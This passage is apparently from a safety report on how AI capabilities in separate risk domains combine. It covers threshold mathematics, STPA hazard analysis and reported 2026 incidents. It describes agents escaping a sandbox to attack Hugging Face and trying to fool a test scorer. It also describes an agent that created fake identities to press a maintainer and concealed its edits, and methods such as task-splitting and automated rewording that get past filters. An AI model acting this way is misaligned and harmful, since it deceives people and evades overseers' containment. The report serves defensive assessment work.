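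Even a flawless count would be only indirect evidence about AI risk. The ToolBench tasks Spera used all involve several tools, so we should expect more joint requirements in them than in everyday use. Two tools needed for the same task may also belong to the same risk domain, and Spera notes that the figures do not show that any safety incident occurred. The count is a reason to take joint requirements seriously, but it doesn't measure how many routes to severe harm contain one.

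### Two claims that do not hold

Spera makes two further claims that would affect how an assessor searches for dangerous combinations, and both are wrong. His main theorem doesn't depend on either.

One claim is that gains in closure are submodular, meaning that a capability adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If this were true, an assessor could search for powerful combinations greedily, adding whichever capability unlocked the most at each step, and be sure of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible gain.

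His own counterexample contradicts the claim. Adding either u1 or u2 alone to an empty set enlarges the closure by one. Adding both enlarges it by three, because together they also generate f, whereas diminishing returns would limit the joint gain to two. The proof treats the size of a closure as its rank. In mathematical structures called matroids, the rank of a set is the number of members needed to generate the rest, and rank does show diminishing returns.

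This error could mislead an assessor in practice. Suppose two capabilities unlock nothing separately but ten others together, while two more each unlock one other on their own. An assessor who can choose two, and takes the one with the larger immediate gain each time, will choose the second pair and gain four capabilities, counting the two chosen. The first pair would have gained twelve. So a search that adds one capability at a time does worst on the combinations that a joint assessment is supposed to find.

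The other claim concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. That would place it among a family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists expect none. But a fast method follows from his own definitions:

1. Compute the closure of the set and check that it contains something forbidden.
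2. Take out one member, compute the closure again, and check that nothing forbidden is left.
3. Put that member back and do the same for each of the others.

Smaller subsets need no separate check, because removing capabilities can never enlarge a closure. A set of ten capabilities therefore needs only eleven quick calculations. A problem with such a method cannot be coNP-complete unless P equals NP, in which case every problem in coNP would have a fast method. Spera's proof translates a problem about minimal transversals into this task. A minimal transversal is a selection that includes at least one member of every group on a list, and that would miss some group if any member were removed. Checking whether a given selection qualifies is just as easy, and the well-known difficulty is in finding all the minimal transversals.

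Two later papers from March 2026 repeat the errors. Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* calls the coNP result the "key computational property" of these sets, and *Safety as Computation*, which applies the framework to dialogue systems, again describes closure gain as submodular.

The number of minimal unsafe sets can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a plan. Suppose that a plan has n steps and that there are two ways of doing each. Every choice of one way per step is a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2ⁿ of them, which is 8 for three steps, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. Spera wants to list these sets once, in advance, and look them up later. The list can become this long even if no rule has many inputs, contrary to what he expects. For example, rules can combine the results of ten steps two at a time, so that none has more than two inputs, and there are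 still 1,024 minimal unsafe sets.

An assessor with only one model to check doesn't need the list. Given M's abilities and the rules for which abilities lead to which harms, a single closure calculation determines whether M can reach anything forbidden. It is harder to learn those rules and to decide whether M "has" an ability that it displays only some of the time.

### What two passes can hide

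Closure treats an ability as present or absent, but tests usually measure how much a model helps. The table gives invented figures for the attempt to take over the laboratory's account. Uplift is how many times more likely a step, or the whole attempt, is to succeed with M than without it.

| Step | Domain | Chance without M | Chance with M | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee into giving up login details | Manipulation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2x |
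| Get past the account's remaining checks | Cyber | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2x |
| Obtain the help before a reviewer closes the account | Biology safeguards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1x |
| Whole attempt | All three | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4x |

Without M, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01. With M, it is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.04. If 25 people each make one independent attempt, M raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 22% to 64%.

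Suppose the company has set separate 3x uplift thresholds for manipulation and cyber. Each team measures 2x and passes the model. Both measurements are correct, yet the uplift for the whole attempt is 4x, which is more than either team would have accepted for an attack in its own domain.

Most real thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's 2023 framework did give a numerical example for "medium" cyber risk, in which key tasks become more than twice as fast. But an attacker who works twice as fast isn't necessarily twice as likely to succeed, so the worked figures are simpler than anything a company could get from its tests.

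The uplift for a whole pathway is the product of the uplifts for its steps. If an assessor knows only that a domain passed, its uplift could be anything below 3x, so two passes allow a combined uplift of almost 9x, and three allow almost 27x. The measured figures are much more useful than the pass results. If two teams each measured 1.5x, the pathway's uplift would be 2.25x, which is within the limit, but the two passes alone could not have shown this.

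Since a probability can't exceed 1, the possible uplift on each step is also limited. If a step succeeds half the time without the model, the uplift on that step can't exceed 2x. A team that tested it against a 3x threshold would pass every model, including one that made success certain.

Multiplying results from separate tests is risky because the tests involve separate groups of people. Suppose 10 people in 100 can manage the manipulation step unaided, 20 can manage the cyber step, and the 10 are all among the 20. Then 10 in 100 can do both, where multiplication would suggest 2. If M raises the numbers to 20 and 40, and the smaller group still falls inside the larger, 20 in 100 can do both, so the uplift for the pair is 2x and the pathway is under the threshold after all. But if people who are good at deceit tend to be bad with computers, the uplift may be well above 4x, because the model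 supplies what each kind of attacker lacks. The two domain results are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which case is true.

### When a single tripwire is enough

Separate thresholds are still enough if every pathway to severe harm has a step that no attacker can skip, and the model crosses the threshold for that step before the pathway as a whole becomes dangerous. This is the rationale for the "tripwires" in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

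In the closure model, which treats each capability as either present or absent, Spera shows that a group of agents is unsafe if and only if its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. So if every minimal unsafe set contains at least one tripwire capability, a model with no tripwire capabilities cannot reach anything forbidden, whatever else it can do.

This also makes the huge number of combinations easier to handle. With ten steps and two ways of doing each, there are 1,024 minimal unsafe sets, but two tripwires cover them all, one on each way of doing the same step. The specialists have to find one step that attackers cannot avoid and every way of carrying it out, but they don't have to foresee every combination.

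Biology is the natural candidate. Suppose someone with little training is trying to make a biological weapon, and M can provide no more biology than a school textbook. M's letters and code would then bring them little closer to making one. If M passed in biology because it lacked the ability, that one result would cover many pathways, provided that "below the threshold" meant almost no help.

When a model's help can be partial, the threshold on the necessary step must also leave room for the help the model gives on other steps. This is easy if the other steps are already likely to succeed. Suppose a pathway's three steps have success chances of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9. A model that made both easy steps certain would raise the overall chance by a factor of only 1.23, so a threshold of 2.4x on the hard step would keep the overall increase under 3x. The account takeover has no such bottleneck. The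 chances of its three steps could rise by factors of up to 10, 5 and 2, so a model can raise the overall chance substantially while helping only modestly with each step.

Model M also shows a weakness that doesn't depend on where the company sets its thresholds. M has already crossed the biology threshold, and the company responded by adding safeguards. An outsider now needs a way around those safeguards more than better help with biology. Getting around them takes manipulation and cyber skills, and M is well below the thresholds for both. When a company responds to a crossed threshold by adding safeguards, someone also has to identify the steps necessary to defeat them and set thresholds for those steps.

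The usual rules for choosing thresholds make that unlikely. Since 2025 OpenAI has tracked a capability fully only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed, as one criterion for tripwires, that a model with the tripwire capability should by default pose a risk to society if widely deployed without mitigations. Such criteria limit false alarms, but they select capabilities that are dangerous on their own. In the three-capability example, neither u1 nor u2 would qualify.

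OpenAI's 2025 framework partly allows for combined pathways. Its second tier, Research Categories, includes abilities that cause no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. However, these categories have no thresholds like those of the tracked categories, and they don't include ordinary skill at writing a convincing letter to a vetting team.

The 2023 version had a similar gap. It included a model that could make "unified, goal-directed plans across a variety of domains", but only at Critical, the highest level of autonomy. The outsider who attacks M's safeguards can make the plan without M's help and use M only for parts of it.

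Tripwires also cover only the pathways that somebody has imagined. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. In 2023 OpenAI called its threshold levels "speculative" and promised to keep looking for unknown categories of risk. That search could find a new domain but miss a pathway that combines two familiar ones, because such a pathway may not look like a new category.

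A tripwire that trips late disrupts little work but may not protect anyone, while an early one interrupts work that would have been harmless. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence of Astra's cyber skill and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, was still holding back its largest planned training run of that type, and had stopped much of its Astra and cyber research until the work could meet a tougher security standard. So a threshold in one domain can stop work before thresholds in other domains are crossed, as OpenAI intended. Interruptions like these also give a company reason to hesitate before setting many more thresholds at lower levels.

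### Lowering the thresholds

If no single step can serve as a tripwire, the company can lower all the thresholds together. Suppose it accepts at most 3x uplift for a whole attempt, and the pathway draws on two domains. It can set each threshold at the square root of 3, about 1.73x. Two uplifts below 1.73x always multiply to less than 3x, so a model that passes in both domains also stays under the limit for the whole pathway. Model M, at 2x in both domains, would exceed both thresholds.

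The highest uniform threshold for k domains is the k-th root of the overall limit. With a limit of 3x, that gives 1.44x for three domains, 1.32x for four and 1.12x for ten. With any higher uniform threshold, a model could be just under it in every domain and still exceed the limit. The thresholds don't have to be equal. A company that finds manipulation easier to control than coding ability could allow 2.5x in cyber and only 1.2x in manipulation, since 2.5 × 1.2 is 3.

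Thresholds this low cause many false alarms. A model with an uplift of 2x in cyber and none in manipulation doubles the chance of a successful takeover, which is within the limit, but it exceeds the 1.73x threshold and so triggers safeguards or delay. At a threshold of 1.12x, almost any useful model will exceed it, and testers will struggle to distinguish so small an uplift from none.

Tightened thresholds can also allow too much combined uplift if k counts domains instead of the steps the model helps with, since one domain may include several steps. Suppose a pathway has two cyber steps and one manipulation step, and the model gives just under 1.73x uplift on each. Every test result is below the threshold, but the combined uplift is almost 5.2x. To avoid this, the cyber team would have to test its two steps as one task, or the company would have to use the cube root instead of the square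 root.

The uplifts must also share a baseline. OpenAI measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, but measures help with AI research against what its own researchers could do in 2024. Each baseline is sensible for its own domain, but multiplying the two results would combine 2021 tools for biology with 2024 tools for AI research, a combination that never existed. The same problem arises if one team tests novices and another tests professionals.

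Multiplying the uplifts for each step also gives the uplift for only a single attempt. Suppose M writes a program that repeatedly rewords a blocked question, and each version has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the filter, the same as a version a person could write without M. The uplift per attempt is then exactly 1x, so no threshold on that figure will be crossed, however tight it is. But a person who gives up after 20 tries has a 2% chance of success, while a program that makes 2,000 tries has an 86% chance.

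## What experiments and incidents show about combined AI capabilities

Model M's 4x uplift comes from invented figures, so it shows only that separate thresholds could miss a dangerous combination. Researchers have tested what happens when an attacker combines several models, and in July 2026 OpenAI accidentally learned what hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) can do together. Much less evidence concerns a single model like M, whose abilities fall in several risk domains. The clearest case is a British government test that went wrong, also in July 2026.

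### Combining models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked whether someone could combine two models to get a harmful result that neither would produce alone. One was a frontier model of the time, which had the skill but refused harmful requests. The other was a weaker, freely available model that rarely refused but often couldn't do the task. The frontier model resembles a safeguarded pass and the weaker one a below-threshold pass, although "safe" here means little more than that a model seldom succeeded alone.

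The UC Berkeley team chose four kinds of task: computer code with a deliberate security flaw, sexually explicit images, hacking scripts, and tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician. For each, they compared asking a single model for the harmful result directly, having a single model do the task in parts, and having two models share the parts. Testing a single model on the divided task let them tell whether a gain came from the second model or from dividing the work.

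| Task | Models | Best result for either model alone | Result together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 43% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 50% |
| Explicit images of unrealistic scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 22% |

Dividing a task into parts and having one model do them all mostly didn't help. At writing flawed code, Claude 3 Opus scored zero either way, and Mistral 7B fell from 24% to 17%. Among the Claude models, only the smallest, Haiku, gained much, going from 4% to 11% on hacking scripts.

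These figures have several weaknesses. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked, because expert checks of all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Leniency alone wouldn't explain the rise from 3% to 43%, since GPT-4 would have been lenient to the single models as well. But code that starts from a frontier model's draft probably looks more polished, and a language model judge may reward polish. The image results are more reliable, because the researchers labelled the images by hand, in shuffled order, without knowing which models had made them. The tweet results are the weakest, since GPT-4 also simulated the users who read the tweets. In that simulation, the gain from combining models grew from 5% with one target to 33% when the same tweets had to work on two people.

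The models also date from 2022 to 2024, so their success rates tell us little about current ones. The trend is more informative, with success generally rising when the team replaced either model with a stronger one, which led them to expect the problem to grow. However, combining models adds less once the weaker one can do the task alone. Mixtral wrote flawed code 25% of the time alone, 31% with Claude 3 Opus, and 24% with Haiku. Today's much stronger open models might therefore raise the combined success rate while reducing how much the frontier model contributes to it.

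Other researchers were already building on the idea by the time Jones and colleagues published the final version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) adapted the set-up into a test of defences. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) combined the models during training, so that the open model keeps the ability and the attacker can use it without the frontier model. Neither paper repeated the original experiment on newer models.

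None of the four tasks crosses a boundary between risk domains. Flawed code and hacking scripts belong to cyber, the tweets belong to manipulation, and both models in each pair worked on the same kind of harm. But the experiments show that M's four verdicts are also limited because they cover only M. An outsider could use M for the steps it accepts and another company's model for a step it refuses. M's assessor can't rule this out from M's results, and whether it is possible may change whenever someone releases a new open model.

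### Harmless pieces inside one model

Other researchers use only one model and split the task into requests, answers or tools that each look acceptable, which is closer to M's case.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that seven agents completed harmful tasks 25 to 76 percentage points more often when the tasks were given as a series of harmless-looking pieces. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that making a model robust to trick requests can't be enough, because someone can infer harmful information from several answers that each seem safe. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) studied agent "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent extra functions. It found that five models differed consistently in how readily two harmless skills led to harmful behaviour, and that some models' safety training interrupted the process.

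The results in *Runaway Reaction* suggest that the differences came mainly from how well each model understood what the two skills did and how one depended on the other. If that is right, a model can become more dangerous by getting better at connecting its existing skills, even if none of those skills changes. That general ability isn't a risk domain, and no company in the earlier table has a threshold for it.

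These studies support the logic of Spera's three-capability example, and they go further than his count of joint requirements in ordinary tool-using tasks because they involve actual harm. But a harmful task can split into pieces that all belong to cyber. The results are therefore consistent with the view that a competent cyber team, testing whole cyber tasks, would find the problem without help from the manipulation team.

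### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a given software flaw and capture a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, and intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

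The agents found a way to leave one another messages through an internal service that supplied them with software. Some then used flaws in that service to reach the internet, from which they attacked Hugging Face. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model, which OpenAI never intended to release and which accounted for most of the activity.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that used the board intensively had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. OpenAI's own count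 is consistent with this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

This is the best evidence so far that agents can do more together than alone. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Some experiments were possible only in a group, because a lone agent gains nothing from an experiment that ends its run. In the group, an agent might risk its own task to see how the system reacted, and other agents would learn from the result after its run had ended.

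METR, however, did not have a matched set of isolated agents try the same problems for comparison, as Jones and colleagues had done with single models. METR acknowledges that it is hard to tell how difficult the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped rather than distracted. The agents also never achieved their main goal, a general way to fool the program that scored the test. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked within a scope that OpenAI had set, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although they said these agents were often unreliable.

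The incident involved both cyber skill and loss of control. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, but long-range autonomy belongs to its Research Categories, which have no such thresholds. The cyber threshold was also of little use during the test, because a threshold that governs release can't protect against harm during measurement. OpenAI relied on a sandbox to contain the models while it measured how well they could break into systems. The sandbox was adequate only if the models' cyber skill was below some level, and the test was meant to measure that skill.

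OpenAI's framework already warned of models that could get past sandboxes, and the company had seen signs of this in May, when, according to its technical report, agents reached the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the evaluation, and the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software service. They took it offline and fixed the known flaws, and cyber testing resumed two days later. The leaders handling the incident didn't realise how much the messages between agents mattered.

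A joint assessment of cyber skill and containment would therefore plausibly have caught the escape, if its results had reached someone who could stop the test. In Leveson's terms, feedback existed but didn't reach the right controller. Assessing one agent at a time would probably have missed the collective danger, because it came from agents reading what others had left, and each agent's contribution could be small.

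*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the system OpenAI now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had not run that kind of monitoring on this evaluation. If the estimate is right, turning on an existing safeguard might have prevented the attack without a joint assessment. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic, and someone would still have had to decide that a cyber test needed monitoring.

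Many agents also changed course because of what other agents wrote. One had recorded that attacking Hugging Face's real systems was outside its instructions, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. The first agent was too ready to accept an instruction from a stranger, even though the message was not especially persuasive. A test of how well a model changes people's opinions wouldn't reveal this weakness. If M's manipulation team found that M was an unremarkable persuader, that finding would not rule out this kind of influence between agents.

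### Fake identities in a cyber test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident at the end of the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times across seven models. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

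In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of those actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. The worst incident came from an agent that wrote malicious code and tried to get an open-source project to adopt it. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

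This is the closest real case to M's account takeover. The maintainer was in the same position as the laboratory employee who can be tricked into giving up login details. The same model supplied both the programming skill needed to write the code and the deceit needed to get it accepted, and no person suggested combining them. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering because it hadn't thought that models with safety training needed that instruction.

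The thresholds in use at the time covered this combination poorly. An assessor of Mythos 5 may have had no threshold for cyber, the main domain, and OpenAI had a cyber threshold for GPT-5.6 Sol but none for persuasion. Even a manipulation threshold like Google DeepMind's might not have helped, because deceiving one maintainer falls well short of it.

AISI had in effect run a joint test by accident when it gave the whole model a hard task and an open internet connection, and the model used more than one kind of ability. A planned test with an invented project and an actor playing the maintainer could have shown the same behaviour without involving the public. So a joint assessment would plausibly have caught this behaviour, but only if the assessor had treated the model itself as a possible attacker. Misuse assessments, like the ones behind M's verdicts, start with a person who has bad intentions,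 and there was no such person in this test.

The test would also have needed enough runs. If Mythos 5 tries something this serious once in 43 runs, roughly the rate AISI saw, and the runs are independent, a team that repeated the test 20 times would miss it about 62% of the time. The true figure is uncertain because the rate is estimated from a single case. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

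AISI traced part of the behaviour to its own mistakes. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. In others, the agent went outside the task even though it had everything it needed to solve it as intended. AISI does not yet know how far the agent reasoned as if the project and its maintainer were real rather than part of the exercise. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. M's biology team made a similar assumption when it tested its vetting staff with applications that people had written themselves.

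### When combining does not help

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that models often do worse on tasks given together than on the same tasks given separately. The experiment put several questions that a model had answered correctly every time on their own into one prompt, then scored each answer again. Accuracy fell for every model on a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 5, among the strongest, lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions together, and some smaller models lost much more. The proposed cause is that models spread a limited amount of reasoning badly across the tasks.

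If a loss of this size cut M's chance of success on both the manipulation step and the cyber step to 93% of its measured value, the uplift for the whole attempt would drop from 4x to about 3.5x, still over a limit of 3x. An attacker could also avoid the loss by asking for each step separately. The finding matters more for an agent that has to manage the whole plan itself, although the experiment used unrelated, harmless questions, whereas each step of a real plan depends on the one before.

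The July incidents also include some cases in which agents held back or failed. On the Hugging Face message board, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but flagged the idea as possible social engineering, and another agent rejected it. Other agents read about the attack, recorded that it was unethical, and left. In AISI's test, 112 of 122 runs involved no unauthorised action. In the worst case, the agent's plan combined two domains, but the deception failed because a human reviewer did an ordinary part of the job well.

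These cases are reassuring about what agents tend to do without instructions, but less so about misuse. A person with bad intentions can decide to combine abilities and ask the model only for the separate parts, each of which may look innocent. For example, an agent that declines to deceive a dataset's owner might still write a convincing letter to that owner for a user who intends to deceive them.

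### The missing measurement

None of this evidence includes the comparison that M's assessor needs, which would test a single model on a pathway with steps in two domains. Testers would measure the model's uplift on each step and on the whole attempt, using the same kind of people and the same baseline, and then check whether uplift on the whole attempt exceeded what they had expected from the separate results. Jones and colleagues used the closest method, with proper comparison conditions, but they varied the models and kept the domain fixed. AISI's case is closest in substance, but it is one unsuccessful attempt with no comparison.

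There is some evidence that one model can use abilities from different domains in a single plan, but it is limited, and no one has yet measured how much this raises the chance of severe harm. Neither incident involved biology, where M's danger lies, and both happened with important safeguards off. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in its test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

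The lack of measurements is only weak evidence that combining capabilities has a small effect. If a developer's manipulation team tests conversations and its cyber team tests networks, neither will measure a pathway that needs both, however large its effect. If AISI had not left an internet connection open for another purpose, it would not have learned that a model would pair malicious code with fake identities.

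## Mapping how one domain's result depends on another

Assessors need a way to search for dangerous combinations before a release, rather than finding them by accident as AISI did. STPA, the hazard analysis method built on Leveson's theory of control, lets them search on paper. Analysts start from outcomes the company can't accept and work back to the decisions that would allow them, whether or not anything breaks. For Model M, they look for places where the biology pass relies on something that only another domain's team could confirm.

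### Losses and hazards

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. In the first, the people with a stake in the system list the losses they can't accept, which the analysis should aim to prevent. M's company might list two: mass deaths from a biological weapon made with M's help, and long delays to legitimate research.

The analysts then draw a boundary around everything the company can at least partly control, and name the hazards inside it. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear power plant can't control the wind and may have no say over where the nearest city is. They can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. M's company can't control who wants a weapon, or how carefully a laboratory's employees guard their passwords. It can control what M will do for whoever holds an account. That gives two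 hazards for the first loss:

- M gives weapon-related biology help to someone the company has not approved.
- Someone outside the company has a working copy of M's weights.

Neither hazard includes a cause, such as a broken filter or a careless reviewer. Leveson and Thomas leave causes out because an analyst who starts from "filter failure" is likely to overlook the others. For example, a stranger using an approved laboratory's account can get the help even when the filter works as the company configured it.

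The analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "M must not give this help to anyone the company has not approved". They also write constraints for when prevention fails, which require the company to detect the breach and limit the harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI systems that people may no longer be able to direct, gives two constraints that suit M well. The first is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. The second is that if they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The wording does not limit "capabilities" to a single domain, so M's biology safeguards could breach the first constraint because of M's coding ability.

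### The control structure

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram showing who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback returns. Command arrows point down the page and feedback arrows point up. Every controller, whether a person or a program, has rules for choosing commands and a process model, its working picture of what it controls. In an airliner, for example, the crew set the automatic brakes, the brake computer operates them, and wheel sensors show whether the aircraft has landed.

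A line on the diagram means only that a command can be sent. It doesn't imply that anyone will send it or obey it. For M, the controllers that matter to the biology pass look like this:

| Who or what decides | Command | Information behind it | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Approve a laboratory for the looser filter | Application, letters, answers to questions | Convincing paperwork is hard to fake |
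| Filter | Block an answer | Wording of the question and the answer | Few people will reword a question thousands of times |
| Account reviewers | Suspend an account | Flags from the monitoring system | A stranger on a laboratory's account behaves differently from its owner |
| Security staff | Let a program read the weights | Access requests and logs | Intruders are no more skilled than those in the last security test |
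| Release committee | Release, restrict or withdraw M | Four domain verdicts | No verdict depends on another |

The last column shows how the domains are connected. M's fluent writing bears on the assumption about paperwork, and its programming skill bears on the assumptions about rewording, strangers and intruders, but the biology team measures neither skill.

Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the information needed to choose safely. M's diagram has this flaw, because the manipulation team reports to the release committee but not to the vetting staff. So the people who know how convincing M's letters are never tell the people who have to judge letters. Similarly, the AWACS crew over Iraq knew about the helicopters, but the pilots did not.

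### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to consider four ways each command could lead to a hazard. Someone may fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or give it for too long or too short a time. Each entry must also state the context, because few commands are dangerous in all circumstances; braking, for example, is correct after landing but wrong in the middle of a take-off.

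| Command | Not given | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a laboratory | A real laboratory waits and its research stalls | The applicant is not a real laboratory | Approval comes before staff have contacted the laboratory | Approval continues after the laboratory has lost control of its account |
| Block an answer | The question seeks weapon-related help in unfamiliar words | The question is legitimate | The block comes after the user has read part of the answer | Checking stops partway through a long conversation |
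| Suspend an account | A stranger is using it | Its owner is using it normally | The stranger already has the help | Access returns before staff know who holds the account |
| Let a program read the weights | Legitimate work stops | An intruder controls the program | Access comes before staff have checked the request | Access continues after the job has ended |

Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, the vetting staff can't strike out "the applicant is not a real laboratory" on the grounds that the account reviewers would soon notice an impostor. STPA analysts assume the worst case, in which the other safeguard may not work or may not suit the situation, and the company would want to avoid approving impostors even if the reviewers would catch them. The rule matters for M because if the vetting staff rely on the reviewers, the reviewers on the filter, and the filter's designers on the vetting staff,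 each team can accept a weakness that no other team is covering.

### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analysts explain how each unsafe action could come about and how a correct command could fail to take effect. In the handbook's brake computer example, an aircraft touches down on a wet runway, and its wheels skim over the water and turn too slowly. The sensors therefore still indicate flight, and the computer doesn't brake. The computer has followed its rules, but its process model is wrong. To cover security, the analysts also ask at each point whether an adversary could forge, alter, block or read the information.

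In one possible scenario for M, vetting staff wrongly approve a laboratory whose application has consistent letters from several supposed colleagues and prompt, knowledgeable answers to every question. They approve it because, in their experience, only a real institution could produce such a file. The staff have followed their procedure, but their process model is out of date because models like M can now write such a file in an afternoon.

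One scenario in which account review fails depends on M's cyber skill. M helps a stranger get past the login checks on a laboratory's account and keep their activity close to its usual pattern. The monitoring system doesn't flag the account, so the reviewers have no reason to act. In a variant, the reviewers correctly and promptly suspend the account, but the hazard remains because the stranger has already moved to another account.

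A separate scenario covers theft of the weights. An intruder uses M to write and debug scripts, takes over a maintenance account that the security staff trust, and copies the weights through it. Vetting, filtering and account review then all fail at once, because none of them applies to a copy on someone else's computer.

M has not become better at biology in any of these scenarios. If the biology team repeated all its tests, it would get the same scores and write the same report.

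Each scenario should lead to a requirement. The vetting staff have to test their procedure on applications that M wrote, and the manipulation team has to pass them its findings. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also suggests that when a loss scenario depends on a capability, the analysis can inform where a company needs a threshold. For M, that would mean a threshold on getting a false application past the vetting staff, which the existing threshold on changing people's opinions doesn't measure.

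### From 1% to 5%

The effect on the biology verdict can be large. Suppose the biology report puts the chance that a determined person defeats the safeguards at 1%, based on testers who worked without M. Suppose 20 such people try each year, and one in ten of those who succeed goes on to cause a disaster. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is then 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 disasters a year, or one every 50 years on average.

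Now suppose the same people use M, which in the earlier invented example raised the chance of taking over a laboratory's account from 1% to 4%. If false applications and automated rewording, which hardly ever worked unaided, add about one more percentage point, the safeguards fail 5% of the time. The residual risk is then 0.1 disasters a year, or one every ten years, which is five times the figure in the biology report, even though that report contains no error about biology.

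A company could truthfully say that these safeguards stop 95 people out of 100, and that figure alone wouldn't reveal the problem. The factor of five also assumes that nothing else changes. If people hear that the safeguards are easier to beat, more than 20 may try, and the risk would then grow more than fivefold. It would grow by less, or not at all, if the biology team had already let its testers use M, which an assessor can often find out by asking the team.

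### Kinds of interaction to look for

Model M's scenarios suggest four kinds of interaction that an assessor could look for in other models. These come from one invented case, not a published classification, though one of them, shared dependence, is a standard concern in safety engineering.

Some routes to harm, such as the account takeover, require a step in one domain to succeed and then a step in another, so the effects of modest help on each step multiply. An assessor finds these routes by following a loss scenario from beginning to end and noting which domain each step belongs to.

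An ability in one domain can also weaken a safeguard in another, even if the ability is harmless on its own. Assessors can search for these cases fairly mechanically. For each safeguard that a pass depends on, they write down what skill a person would need to get around it, which team measures that skill, and whether the team measured it for that purpose. This would turn up the case of M's letters and the vetting staff on the first attempt.

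Shared dependence means that several verdicts rest on one monitor or one untested assumption. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, borrow two terms from traditional safety engineering. In a common-mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. In a common-cause failure, a single event such as a flood knocks out several systems at about the same time. They describe skill at AI research, in an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, as a possible common cause for the other domains, since a model that speeds up AI development could raise every other ability.

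M's company might build both its filter and its monitoring system by further training M. McDermid and colleagues warn that the underlying model's limitations may affect both in the same way, and that even two separate models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If the filter and the monitor each miss 10% of dangerous requests, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same requests. Testing each one separately would show a 10% miss rate in either case.

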